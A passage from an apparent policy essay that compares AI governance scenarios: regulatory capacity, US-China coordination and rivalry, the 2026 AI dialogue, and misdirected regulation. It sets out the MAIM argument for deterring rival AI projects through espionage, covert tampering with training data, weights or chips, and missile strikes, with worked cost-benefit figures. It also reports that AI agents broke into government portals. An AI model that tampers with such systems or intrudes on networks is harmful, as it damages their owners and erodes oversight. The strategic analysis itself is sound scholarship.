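Belfield's design connects the variables without merging them. A country with no working regulator would fail certification and lose access to chips, so it would need domestic regulatory capacity to join the international regime. The agreement would also build on American export controls, which began as a measure against China, and use them as an incentive for countries to coordinate. The allied project would start among friendly countries and turn to agreements with adversaries in its last phase. That suggests that "international coordination" itself covers two variables, coordination within a bloc and coordination across blocs.

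In September 2024, when the American reporting order was still in force, Belfield described frontier AI regulation as government policy in the US, China, the EU and the UK. The order's revocation removed the American part of that foundation, but the EU's rules and the chip controls stayed in place. Because Belfield's design treats these parts separately, a reader can still see which one is missing, which would have been harder with a single programme of "AI cooperation".

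Ansari assesses 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and matches them to four scenarios: domestic regulation, bilateral agreements, verification of a multilateral treaty, and self-regulation by industry. The techniques for domestic regulation are much more advanced than those for verifying a treaty. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who uses how many chips and for how long. Software can recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy, at least when the customer isn't trying to hide it. Verifying a treaty is much harder because a state could help its own companies cheat. Chips that reliably count their own computations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, by an estimate that Ansari cites, and another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread.

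A government could learn a great deal about its own developers years before it could check a rival's, so domestic capacity and international coordination have different timetables for purely technical reasons. A planner who scores both on one scale would have trouble representing the years in between, when there are strict regulators but no verifiable treaty.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, go in the opposite direction and bundle the choices. Their research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction a likely result of the current path, sets out four regimes. Each contains a view of what governments do at home and what they do to one another:

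- **US National Project:** the US government races to build advanced AI and to gain unilateral control over AI development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** the government mostly leaves companies alone, and countries go on competing.
- **Off Switch and Halt:** states build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, then use them for an agreed global halt.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** countries restrain one another by threatening to disrupt each other's AI projects.

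The National Project and Light-Touch regimes would sit close together on a scale from race to cooperation, since both involve rivalry and neither involves a treaty. But they differ in whether the state controls the developers, which changes most of what a regulator, a company or a spy would need to do. Regimes that bundle several dimensions together are easy to remember, but they leave out some combinations, such as strict domestic law without a national race or a halt, which is close to what the EU has been trying to build.

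### Crossing the three variables

A small example shows what separate variables add. It has three variables, each either high or low. Domestic regulatory capacity is high if the main AI powers can see what their developers do and enforce rules on them. International coordination is high if these powers have a working agreement that limits or checks the most advanced AI. Rivalry is high if the United States and China are hostile and each is trying hard to get ahead.

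If high rivalry meant a race in which each side gives up safety or regulation to be first, high governance capacity under high rivalry would be nearly a contradiction, and the single-axis view would be true by definition. Defining rivalry as hostility leaves open whether governance capacity and rivalry can vary independently.

| World | Capacity | Coordination | Rivalry | In a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
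| Joint regime | High | High | Low | Regulators license developers at home and share inspectors abroad |
| Arms control | High | High | High | Enemies keep a narrow treaty, and each makes its own companies obey it |
| Patchwork | High | Low | Low | Relations are good, but each country has its own strict and incompatible law |
| Fortress | High | Low | High | Each state controls its laboratories closely and tells the other nothing |
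| Borrowed inspectors | Low | High | Low | Friendly states with weak regulators hand the checking to a common agency |
| Paper treaty | Low | High | High | Enemies promise limits that neither can impose on its own companies |
| Free-for-all | Low | Low | High | Companies run ahead in the name of national competition |
| Calm neglect | Low | Low | Low | Nobody feels threatened and nobody regulates |

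The paper treaty, in which rival governments coordinate effectively with little domestic regulation, can be ruled out. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a government that can't see into their laboratories can't promise what they will do, and its rival would know this. Cold War arms treaties could work without much domestic regulation because they limited missiles that the governments themselves owned. Governments without this oversight could still sign a treaty, but this example counts coordination as high only if the agreement works.

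The Borrowed inspectors scenario has the same gap between promise and capacity, and a strict analyst might remove it as well. However, governments on friendly terms could let a common agency into their companies' data centres, because they don't expect it to spy for an enemy. They would still need enough authority to make the companies admit the inspectors. This world seems fragile, but I see no contradiction in it.

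As of late 2026, the easiest variables to assess are the two that describe relations between the United States and China. Rivalry is high, and no binding agreement between them limits advanced AI. Allies coordinate better, since the American, British, Japanese and other safety institutes formed a network to test frontier models, but the network doesn't include China.

Capacity differs by country. The United States is on the low side because no federal law has replaced the revoked reporting order, although some states, including California, regulate frontier developers. China is on the high side, at least for control over the output of public chatbots. The EU is high on paper because its AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. But Ansari notes that the EU, like the US and the UK, has relied on computing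 figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

The United States therefore falls in the free-for-all and China in the fortress, although both are in the same world. The EU has rules that would suit a fortress or a patchwork, and isn't one of the two main rivals. The example fails because rivalry and coordination describe relations between states, while capacity describes a single state. Giving the United States and China separate capacity variables makes 16 combinations, and adding one for the EU makes 32.

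### Getting back to a usable number

The main drawback of splitting governance and rivalry into several variables is that the number of combinations grows. Each extra variable also needs its own evidence. Scenario builders who split the variables therefore have to find some way to reduce the number of combinations again.

One way to handle several dimensions is to choose a few contrasting worlds. Kilian and colleagues used a clustering program to reduce their combinations to four futures. In one, "Accelerating Change", blocs of countries compete for dominance in AI, yet governance and safety standards do fairly well. A single axis from race to cooperation would have excluded this future, and Kilian and colleagues note that similar scenario sets seldom include such combinations. But the program grouped the ratings from lowest to highest, so the four futures also run roughly from mild to severe,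 which reduces the study's 14 dimensions to something close to one scale.

Choosing by hand avoids this but depends on the chooser's judgement. CFG used expert groups alongside its morphological analysis and didn't claim its approach was universally replicable. A reasonable rule is to keep worlds in which the same plan would fail for different reasons.

The other way is to hold one variable constant. A planner who expects hostility between Washington and Beijing to last until 2030 can assume high rivalry throughout. With the paper treaty excluded, three of the eight worlds remain: arms control, the fortress and the free-for-all. Suppose Britain plans to rely on American safety tests when deciding which AI systems to allow in its hospitals. In the arms control world, the plan could work, because governments already exchange some results. In the fortress, the tests exist but Washington may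 keep them secret, so Britain could respond by negotiating access. In the free-for-all, there may be no reliable tests to share, so Britain would have to build its own testing capacity.

The planner still has to decide which variable to hold constant. An American regulator might reasonably hold rivalry constant but not American capacity, because its own decisions would change that capacity. A diplomat preparing talks with Beijing could hold American capacity constant and vary rivalry. Both would occasionally need to check whether the variable they held constant had changed. If relations between the two powers improved, for example, the patchwork and the joint regime would become possible again, and a plan that assumed lasting hostility would not have prepared for them.

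## Managed rivalry, mutual deterrence and war as distinct great-power states

In the eight-world example, rivalry was either high or low. That was enough to tell a fortress from a patchwork, but it groups very different relationships together. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Ten years later they were still enemies, but they had a hotline and had just agreed to limit their missiles.

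Great-power relations arguably have at least four states: cooperation, managed rivalry, mutual deterrence and armed conflict. In managed rivalry, countries keep competing but agree on limits, communication channels or rules that make accidents and escalation less likely. In mutual deterrence, each side holds back because the other could punish it or sabotage its work.

| State | What holds it in place | What an outsider would see | What could end it |
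|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Both sides gain from joint limits and can check them | Inspectors, shared test results, few limits on the chip trade | One side stops trusting the checks or sees a chance of a decisive lead |
| Managed rivalry | Both sides fear an accident, and trade gives each something to lose | Summits and hotlines alongside export controls and accusations of spying | An incident that the channels fail to explain, or a leader who sees no use for them |
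| Mutual deterrence | Each side believes the other can spot a dangerous project and stop it | Heavy espionage, public warnings, little open conflict | One side protects its projects too well, or thinks it can finish before the other reacts |
| Armed conflict | Neither side can win quickly, and each fears the terms of a peace | Attacks on bases, factories or data centres, and broken supply chains | Exhaustion, a ceasefire or defeat |

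These states are worth separating mainly because the same policy can help in one and do harm in another. Suppose American companies make their data centres much harder to hack. In a managed rivalry this is good practice because it prevents theft. Under mutual deterrence it could be dangerous, because Beijing would lose its means of stopping a project it feared and might act before the security work was finished.

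The states can overlap. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was an agreement between rivals that served deterrence, because it limited missile defences and so left each superpower exposed to the other's retaliation. One way to tell which state matters more is to ask what would happen if part of the arrangement disappeared. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and nuclear deterrence between it and Russia survived.

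### The US-China dialogue as a test of managed rivalry

Relations between Washington and Beijing in 2026 look most like managed rivalry. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Beijing then confirmed that the two countries would hold formal talks on AI. Both governments worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

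The talks grew out of trade diplomacy. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, places the September exchanges on AI within consultations on economic and trade issues. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both those consultations and the AI talks. The dialogue therefore has experienced negotiators and regular meetings, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it.

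On 25 September, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents and to hold a continuing dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A Chinese official called it an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

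In remarks on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the talks should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. He also told his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the countries.

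Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI should never carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. The nearest precedent is a narrower agreement from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

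| Subject | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Each side can warn the other directly of serious AI incidents | Which incidents count, who answers, and what happens after an alert |
| Dialogue | Talks on the risks and benefits of AI; Bessent also expects them to compare testing practices | Whether developers would have to do anything differently |
| Military decisions | By Bessent's account, a human takes part in every major military operation | What counts as major, whether a human must approve each strike, and how either side could check |

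EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published on 17 November, describes the gaps in the incident channel. These gaps would matter in an emergency. Earlier in 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal and several American government pages, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese ministry's network in the same way, Washington would have to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to report, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. Without an agreed threshold, silence from Washington could mean that it had missed the intrusion, thought it trivial or ordered it.

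The military understanding has a similar gap. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with humans. A commander who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute has formally taken part in the decision but has not had time to assess each target.

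Competition has continued throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in foreign data centres. The Treasury, which leads the American side of the AI dialogue, wrote the rule for the Commerce Department with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

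This only just fits the definition of managed rivalry, because the two governments have agreed on channels and one spoken limit but have published no rules for either. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which probably rules out a stronger arrangement for now. A modest next step would be to discuss what developers must do before they release a system, as Gilad Abiri suggests in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business publication Caixin. But the United States would then have to promise something about its own companies, and no federal law sets such duties.

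The two governments scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. It is unclear whether that round took place, as the Czech report on the Shenzhen understanding, from about 30 November, doesn't mention it. One missed or postponed meeting wouldn't end a managed rivalry, but several in a row would suggest that one side no longer needed the arrangement.

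### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In theory, mutual deterrence doesn't need a dialogue. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI work at Meta, argue that the leading AI powers are already in a form of mutual deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

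The deterrence argument starts with two outcomes a government would fear if a rival were close to building superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might lose control of its AI, which could endanger every country, or it might keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else. Both outcomes threaten the government's survival, so it has a reason to stop the project even without knowing which is more likely. If the rival expects this, it has a reason not to begin.

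Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures that a government might use:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies learn what the rival is building by reading developers' messages or breaking into their phones.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers quietly tamper with training data, model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) or chips, so that the finished AI performs badly.
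3. **Overt cyberattacks.** Hackers visibly disable the cooling or power supply of a data centre.
4. **Kinetic attacks.** Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or their power plants. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this is probably unnecessary.
5. **Broader hostilities.** The government attacks or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The lower steps are supposed to make the higher ones unnecessary. A training run can go wrong for many innocent reasons, which helps disguise sabotage. A government that suspects sabotage but can't prove it may feel less pressure to retaliate.

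This deniability also means that a real accident can be mistaken for sabotage, a drawback the paper doesn't emphasise. A Chinese laboratory whose largest training run failed during a trade crisis might blame the Americans even if the real cause was a software bug. An incident channel would help only if Beijing believed a denial from a government known to plan such operations.

The first of MAIM's three conditions is visibility, since a government can't stop a project it doesn't know about. Barnett and Scher also require each side to have enough visibility, along with the ability to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect most of the information to come from espionage at first. Later, the threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might carry these out and, to protect the owner's secrets, report only whether a site was building a dangerous new model.

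Red lines are also necessary, because a threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that neither side mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want governments to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that only run consumer services. The clearest danger sign in their account is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next.

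Finally, sabotage has to work, so *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends developing more capable cyberattacks against AI projects. It also proposes formal understandings, modelled on the 1972 treaty, that neither side will fortify its data centres. To limit the harm if a strike happens, it recommends building new data centres far from cities.

### When sabotage pays

A simple condition, offered here only as an illustration, makes the logic easier to examine. Sabotage pays for a government if

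chance of success × expected loss from the rival's success > cost of the operation + expected loss from escalation.

Suppose country A thinks that country B's project, if completed, has a 40% chance of making B dominant. A would lose 500 in some common unit if B became dominant, so its expected loss from B completing the project is 200. A covert operation would use resources worth 5 and have a 50% chance of stopping the project, which would reduce that expected loss by 100. It would also have a 10% chance of causing a crisis in which A would lose 600, an expected loss of 60. Sabotage is worthwhile for A in this case because the expected benefit of 100 exceeds the combined expected loss of 65.

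Now suppose that B improves its security until a covert operation has only a 10% chance of success. A missile strike would still work 90% of the time, but it has a 40% chance of causing the crisis. For simplicity, it also costs 5.

| Situation | A's option | Chance × loss | Cost + escalation | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security | Covert sabotage | 0.5 × 200 = 100 | 5 + 60 = 65 | Yes |
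| Strong security | Covert sabotage | 0.1 × 200 = 20 | 5 + 60 = 65 | No |
| Strong security | Missile strike | 0.9 × 200 = 180 | 5 + 240 = 245 | No |
| Strong security, B close to finishing | Missile strike | 0.9 × 300 = 270 | 5 + 240 = 245 | Yes |

In the last row, B's progress has raised A's expected loss from 200 to 300. Covert sabotage still isn't worthwhile, since 0.1 × 300 is only 30. A therefore does nothing while the danger looks moderate, and then has a reason to fire missiles. If B's security had stayed weak, covert sabotage would have been A's better choice even at this stage, with a net gain of 85 (150 − 65) compared with 25 (270 − 245) for missiles.

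Even if sabotage is worthwhile for A, the threat of it deters B only if B expects to lose by going ahead. Suppose that the project costs B 100 and is worth 300 if it succeeds. If B expects A to sabotage it with a 50% chance of success, B's expected gain is still 0.5 × 300 − 100 = 50, so it goes ahead. A then sabotages the project, and the two countries are in a covert conflict that neither side's threats have prevented. To deter B, sabotage would have to work more than two thirds of the time, or A would have to add a punishment that set B back by more than 50.

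This is presumably why the top of the ladder includes threats against non-AI targets, which Hendrycks and colleagues say could deter a project long before it goes online.

### Objections to mutual sabotage

The last row of the table is close to an objection to MAIM in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues that AI could improve surveillance inside AI projects until insiders and hackers could no longer do much damage. Deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. The paper otherwise credits MAIM with a real advantage over racing, since both sides slow down under mutual deterrence.

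*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates part of this objection. It argues that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles. Burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still sabotage the site during construction. But this mostly shows that missiles would get through, which the objection already accepts. On hacking and insiders, the paper says only that the threat would remain. AI should help both attackers and defenders, so it is hard to say which side will gain more, and the answer may change from year to year.

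Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI developers to protect model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. Security that keeps out a criminal gang also makes a laboratory somewhat harder for a foreign intelligence service to enter. Some level of security might stop gangs but not governments, though AI tools that make gangs better at hacking would narrow the gap between their abilities.

Another problem is that rivals may disagree about whether a state has crossed a red line. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that a state can expect its project to be disabled if any rival believes that it poses an unacceptable risk. The most nervous rival therefore sets the line. Companies also hand over their research to AI one task at a time, so an intelligence recursion might have no obvious beginning. One government could think that its project was well short of the line while a rival thought that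 the project had crossed it months earlier. Inspections would reduce this danger, but Hendrycks and colleagues call the kind they have in mind "speculative but increasingly plausible".

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see has happened, whereas MAIM threatens a first strike against something that is not yet an attack, based on intelligence that might be wrong. The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI partly because governments couldn't verify it. A government that relies on sabotage can act on suspicion without proof, but it will then sometimes attack harmless projects.

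Past cases of sabotage do not settle whether the threat of sabotage deters. Barnett and Scher list American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, and Iran and North Korea were much weaker than the United States. In each case the target had gone ahead despite the risk, and North Korea has nuclear weapons today. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions a closer parallel from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

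Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that superintelligence would frighten governments more than one additional nuclear power did. They may be right, and the expected loss from the rival's success in the illustration would then be larger. But the government would have to believe in the danger early enough to act.

The paper claims that MAIM stabilises relations "without lengthy treaty negotiations", but governments would have to negotiate the agreed escalation ladders, formal limits on fortification and inspections that the paper also recommends. MAIM might therefore work better as a supplement to managed rivalry than as an alternative to it. The September agreement and Bessent's reported remarks do not mention sabotage or red lines, so any mutual deterrence over AI is still tacit.

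### War and Taiwan

Relations can worsen one step at a time through the four states in the table or jump straight to a later one. War over AI would probably develop as in the illustration, with fear of a project leading to a strike on a data centre and then to retaliation. But the United States and China could also go to war over Taiwan while their AI dialogue was running normally.

At the May summit, Xi warned that China and the United States could come into conflict if they mishandled Taiwan, Commersant reported. The American fact sheet didn't mention the island, although Taiwan featured prominently in the private talks, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals*. So the two governments had agreed on "strategic stability" without resolving the dispute most likely to end it. A scenario builder who watches only AI policy would probably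 miss the warning signs of a war over Taiwan.

Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war over Taiwan that stopped production would slow AI development in America and every other country that buys them. A war that began with strikes on data centres might leave the factories intact but destroy the largest AI projects. A hospital system that rents AI from an American company would want spare chips in case of the first kind of war and a second supplier in case of the other.

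Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making high-end chips in the United States to reduce this risk. Domestic factories would make a war over Taiwan less damaging for Americans, but they might also weaken one American reason to prevent it. Export controls could likewise weaken one of China's reasons to avoid war, since China loses less from the closure of Taiwanese factories if it can't buy their best chips. Neither effect is likely to determine whether China attacks, because its claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry.

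### Scenario sets that divide the matter differently

The four states assume two powers that are roughly equal. RAND has published a set of eight scenarios that also covers worlds where they are not, in Pavel, Ke and colleagues, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. One axis is how centralised the development of AGI is, and the other is the geopolitical outcome, meaning which countries gain or lose power. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), the newsletter that announced the report, describes three of the eight:

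- **Cold War 2:** many actors develop AGI, and this strengthens America's rivals, especially China.
- **The New '90s:** development is centralised, and the United States gains power while others trail behind, much as it did after the Soviet collapse.
- **The Corked Bottle:** a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development by multiple actors.

The New '90s fits none of the four states. Relations might be calm, but only because China could no longer compete, and Washington would have little need for a hotline or a treaty. A fifth state, dominance by one power, would cover this world. MAIM is meant to prevent that outcome, so its supporters would expect sabotage before any power achieved dominance. In The Corked Bottle, relations jump from rivalry to something like cooperation after a shared disaster.

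RAND treats the balance of power as a result of how AGI develops. This suits a study of what AGI could do to nations, but it is less useful to a planner who wants to know how current great-power relations will affect AI policy.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman also arrive at eight worlds in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They combine the answers to three questions: whether AI will lead to sudden superintelligence or gradual productivity gains, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. None of these questions is about how hostile the United States and China are to each other, which is reasonable in an article about what Washington should do.

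Sullivan and Feldman's second question, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, also matters for deterrence. If China can copy an American breakthrough within months, a lead is worth less, and Beijing has less reason to risk sabotage to prevent one. If breakthroughs are hard to copy, falling behind could be permanent, which strengthens the case for sabotage. Sullivan and Feldman also warn that confident policy arguments rest on hidden assumptions about these questions. Advocates of putting frontier research first assume that breakthroughs will compound and be hard to replicate, while advocates of spreading American systems abroad often assume the opposite.

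Experts also disagree about whether faster AI development makes relations between the great powers more dangerous. The Perry World House volume, produced with RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, predicts that the race will intensify. It includes papers on how AGI could cause instability, but also Kreps's argument that speed could help. Her title, "Racing Toward Clarity", suggests one reason. Governments may be most dangerous to each other while they are guessing what the other side has, and faster development could shorten that period.

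Hendrycks and colleagues fear the opposite, that a rival's rapid progress would tempt governments to act before they lost the chance. In the illustration, faster progress would shorten the period in which a missile strike would be worthwhile, as Kreps's argument requires. But it would also make that period start sooner, perhaps before Washington and Beijing have agreed on who answers the incident channel.

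## Governance that is strong but aimed at the wrong thing

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

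The United States scored low on domestic regulatory capacity in the eight-world example, yet one letter took two leading models off the world market. American officials have a lot of power over who may use a model but fairly little over how its developer tests it. A scale from weak to strong governance doesn't capture this difference in governance aim, the harm or goal at which a state directs its rules and powers.

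### Crossing capacity with aim

Suppose the harm that matters most is that AI helps someone make a dangerous pathogen. Four governments could respond as follows.

| | Aimed at the harm | Aimed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **High capacity** | Skilled inspectors test new models for help with pathogens and can stop a release | Equally skilled inspectors test whether chatbots criticise the government |
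| **Low capacity** | The law requires pathogen tests, but the agency has no biologists | The law requires labels on chatbots, and nobody checks them |

More money and staff would fix governance that is weak but aimed at the right problem. If governance is strong but aimed at the wrong problem, they would pay for more of the wrong inspections. Governance that is both weak and misdirected has two advantages over the strong, misdirected kind, though it looks worse. It leaves people alone, and it hasn't convinced anyone that the pathogen problem is under control.

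Some invented numbers show when extra capacity does harm. Let H be the harm without any governance, and c the state's capacity, from 0 to 1. The state aims a share a of its capacity at the harm and the rest elsewhere. S is the damage it would do if it aimed full capacity elsewhere, for example by blocking useful research. Then

total harm = H − c × [a × H − (1 − a) × S].

Extra capacity reduces the total only if a × H is larger than (1 − a) × S. With H at 100 and S at 50, the state has to aim more than a third of its capacity at the harm.

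| Share aimed at the harm | Weak state (c = 0.2) | Strong state (c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92 | 68 |
| 10% | 107 | 128 |

The strong state has both the best and the worst result, so a scenario set that varies only governance strength will tend to leave out futures in which a capable state makes things worse. GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, which pairs tight state control with insecure AI, is one of the few that come close to describing such a future.

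### The OECD's four scenarios

One published set of scenarios varies what governance puts first. The Global Strategy Group of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, met for a day and a half in October 2024 to discuss the future of global AI governance. Non-member countries, business and trade unions joined for part of the meeting, which concentrated on emerging and developing economies (OECD, 2024).

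The OECD built its four scenarios mainly from two axes, "safety and responsibility" and "inclusion and access". The global system achieves both in the ideal scenario and neither in the worst. In each of the other two, it prioritizes one goal at the expense of the other. These two might get the same score on a weak-to-strong scale of governance, though a country that can't get good AI has a very different problem from one where unsafe AI is widespread.

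The worst case doesn't specify whether governments tried and failed or never tried, which a planner would want to know. Both axes also describe goals that nearly everybody approves of, so a government that uses its AI powers to watch its critics has no obvious place in the matrix.

### Five ways to aim badly

Regulators are usually held accountable for harm their licensees cause, but seldom for harm that results from their own delays. American nuclear power is the standard example. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978. For most of that time, coal supplied about half of American electricity, and its air pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. Preventing those deaths was not part of the commission's job. In 2024 Congress told the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that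 licensing would not needlessly limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

In the commission's defence, utilities cancelled many reactors because demand grew more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing became expensive. Congress had also created the commission in the 1970s to replace an agency whose safety judgements people doubted because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI policy overlooks addiction and the loss of human skills, partly because companies have so much influence over what counts as AI safety. One reply is that pandemics deserve more attention because, unlike the loss of a skill, they cannot be reversed.

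Strong regulation can end up protecting incumbents through regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the officials who are supposed to oversee it. The economist George Stigler thought this was normal, writing that regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new airline into the main American routes since its creation in 1938. AI seems prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

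A possible example is a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the government could block a model only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, only federal judges in Washington could halt a model, and AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries. Anthropic called these sensible policies that it had advocated openly since June. Anthropic had lost two products because of a letter in June, so it has a selfish reason to want a judge involved, but it also has a fairly good argument for one.

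*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disputes the capture reading more generally, arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. OpenAI is at least a partial exception, since it told the Senate in 2023 that it supported licensing or registration for the most capable models (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). Companies can also lobby for an exemption. MacCarthy's *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) attributes the apparent absence of open models from Washington's voluntary safety reviews partly to a campaign led by Nvidia, which sells chips to the people who run such models.

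**Using state power to race.** The powers that let a government inspect and direct developers also let it hurry them. The Soviet state had about as much control over its Mayak plutonium plant as any government has had over an industrial site, and it used that control to catch up with the American bomb. From 1949 the plant released radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers drank from, and in 1957 a waste tank exploded. According to an essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, American AI policy reflects a milder version of this thinking, since it assumes that denying models to rivals keeps the US ahead and that the US can't regulate at home because China won't.

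Supporters of racing reply that a lead gives the leader time to be cautious. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives them some support, because a bigger lead in it lets the leader be safer. But that leader uses its lead for safety because it wants its AI to work. A government that responds to every gain in its lead by demanding a bigger one never uses the lead for safety.

Governments can turn safety powers into surveillance or censorship. Enforcing limits on who may use a model, or for what, requires records of who the users are and what they ask, and officials can use those records for other purposes. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. The same rules cover discrimination, privacy and political speech.

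Some people would object that China's rules are not a safety power gone wrong, since controlling political content was an open purpose from the start. The concern about misused safety powers is perhaps more useful for democracies. After the June directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider controls for establishing users' nationality. Such controls need not be sinister, since banks already check their customers' identities. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) would build free-speech protections into any licensing system for models, though it is unclear whether a model counts as speech. How far rulers might abuse such powers depends on the regime.

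Strong rules can stay fixed on an old technology because lawmakers describe a danger in the form it takes when they write the rule, and agencies and lawyers then build their procedures around that description. American export controls, for example, treat giving certain biological information to a foreigner as an export, even if both people are in the United States. The rules were meant to stop weapons know-how from spreading. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) shows how they now get in the way of testing whether AI models could help build biological weapons. Many of the best testers are foreign, and a licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests within weeks. A company can wait for a licence, use only American testers or risk breaking the law.

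Bloomfield and colleagues also see some good in the controls, because a developer that might be liable if its public model gave controlled information to foreigners has a reason to test carefully. Experts from 43 mostly allied countries can often receive information under the Commerce Department's rules without a licence, although the State Department's rules on military agents are much stricter. The article gives no count of tests that companies delayed or dropped. Its main evidence of practical trouble is a complaint from OpenAI, which was asking for a general authorisation.

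### Whether restricting open-weight models would backfire

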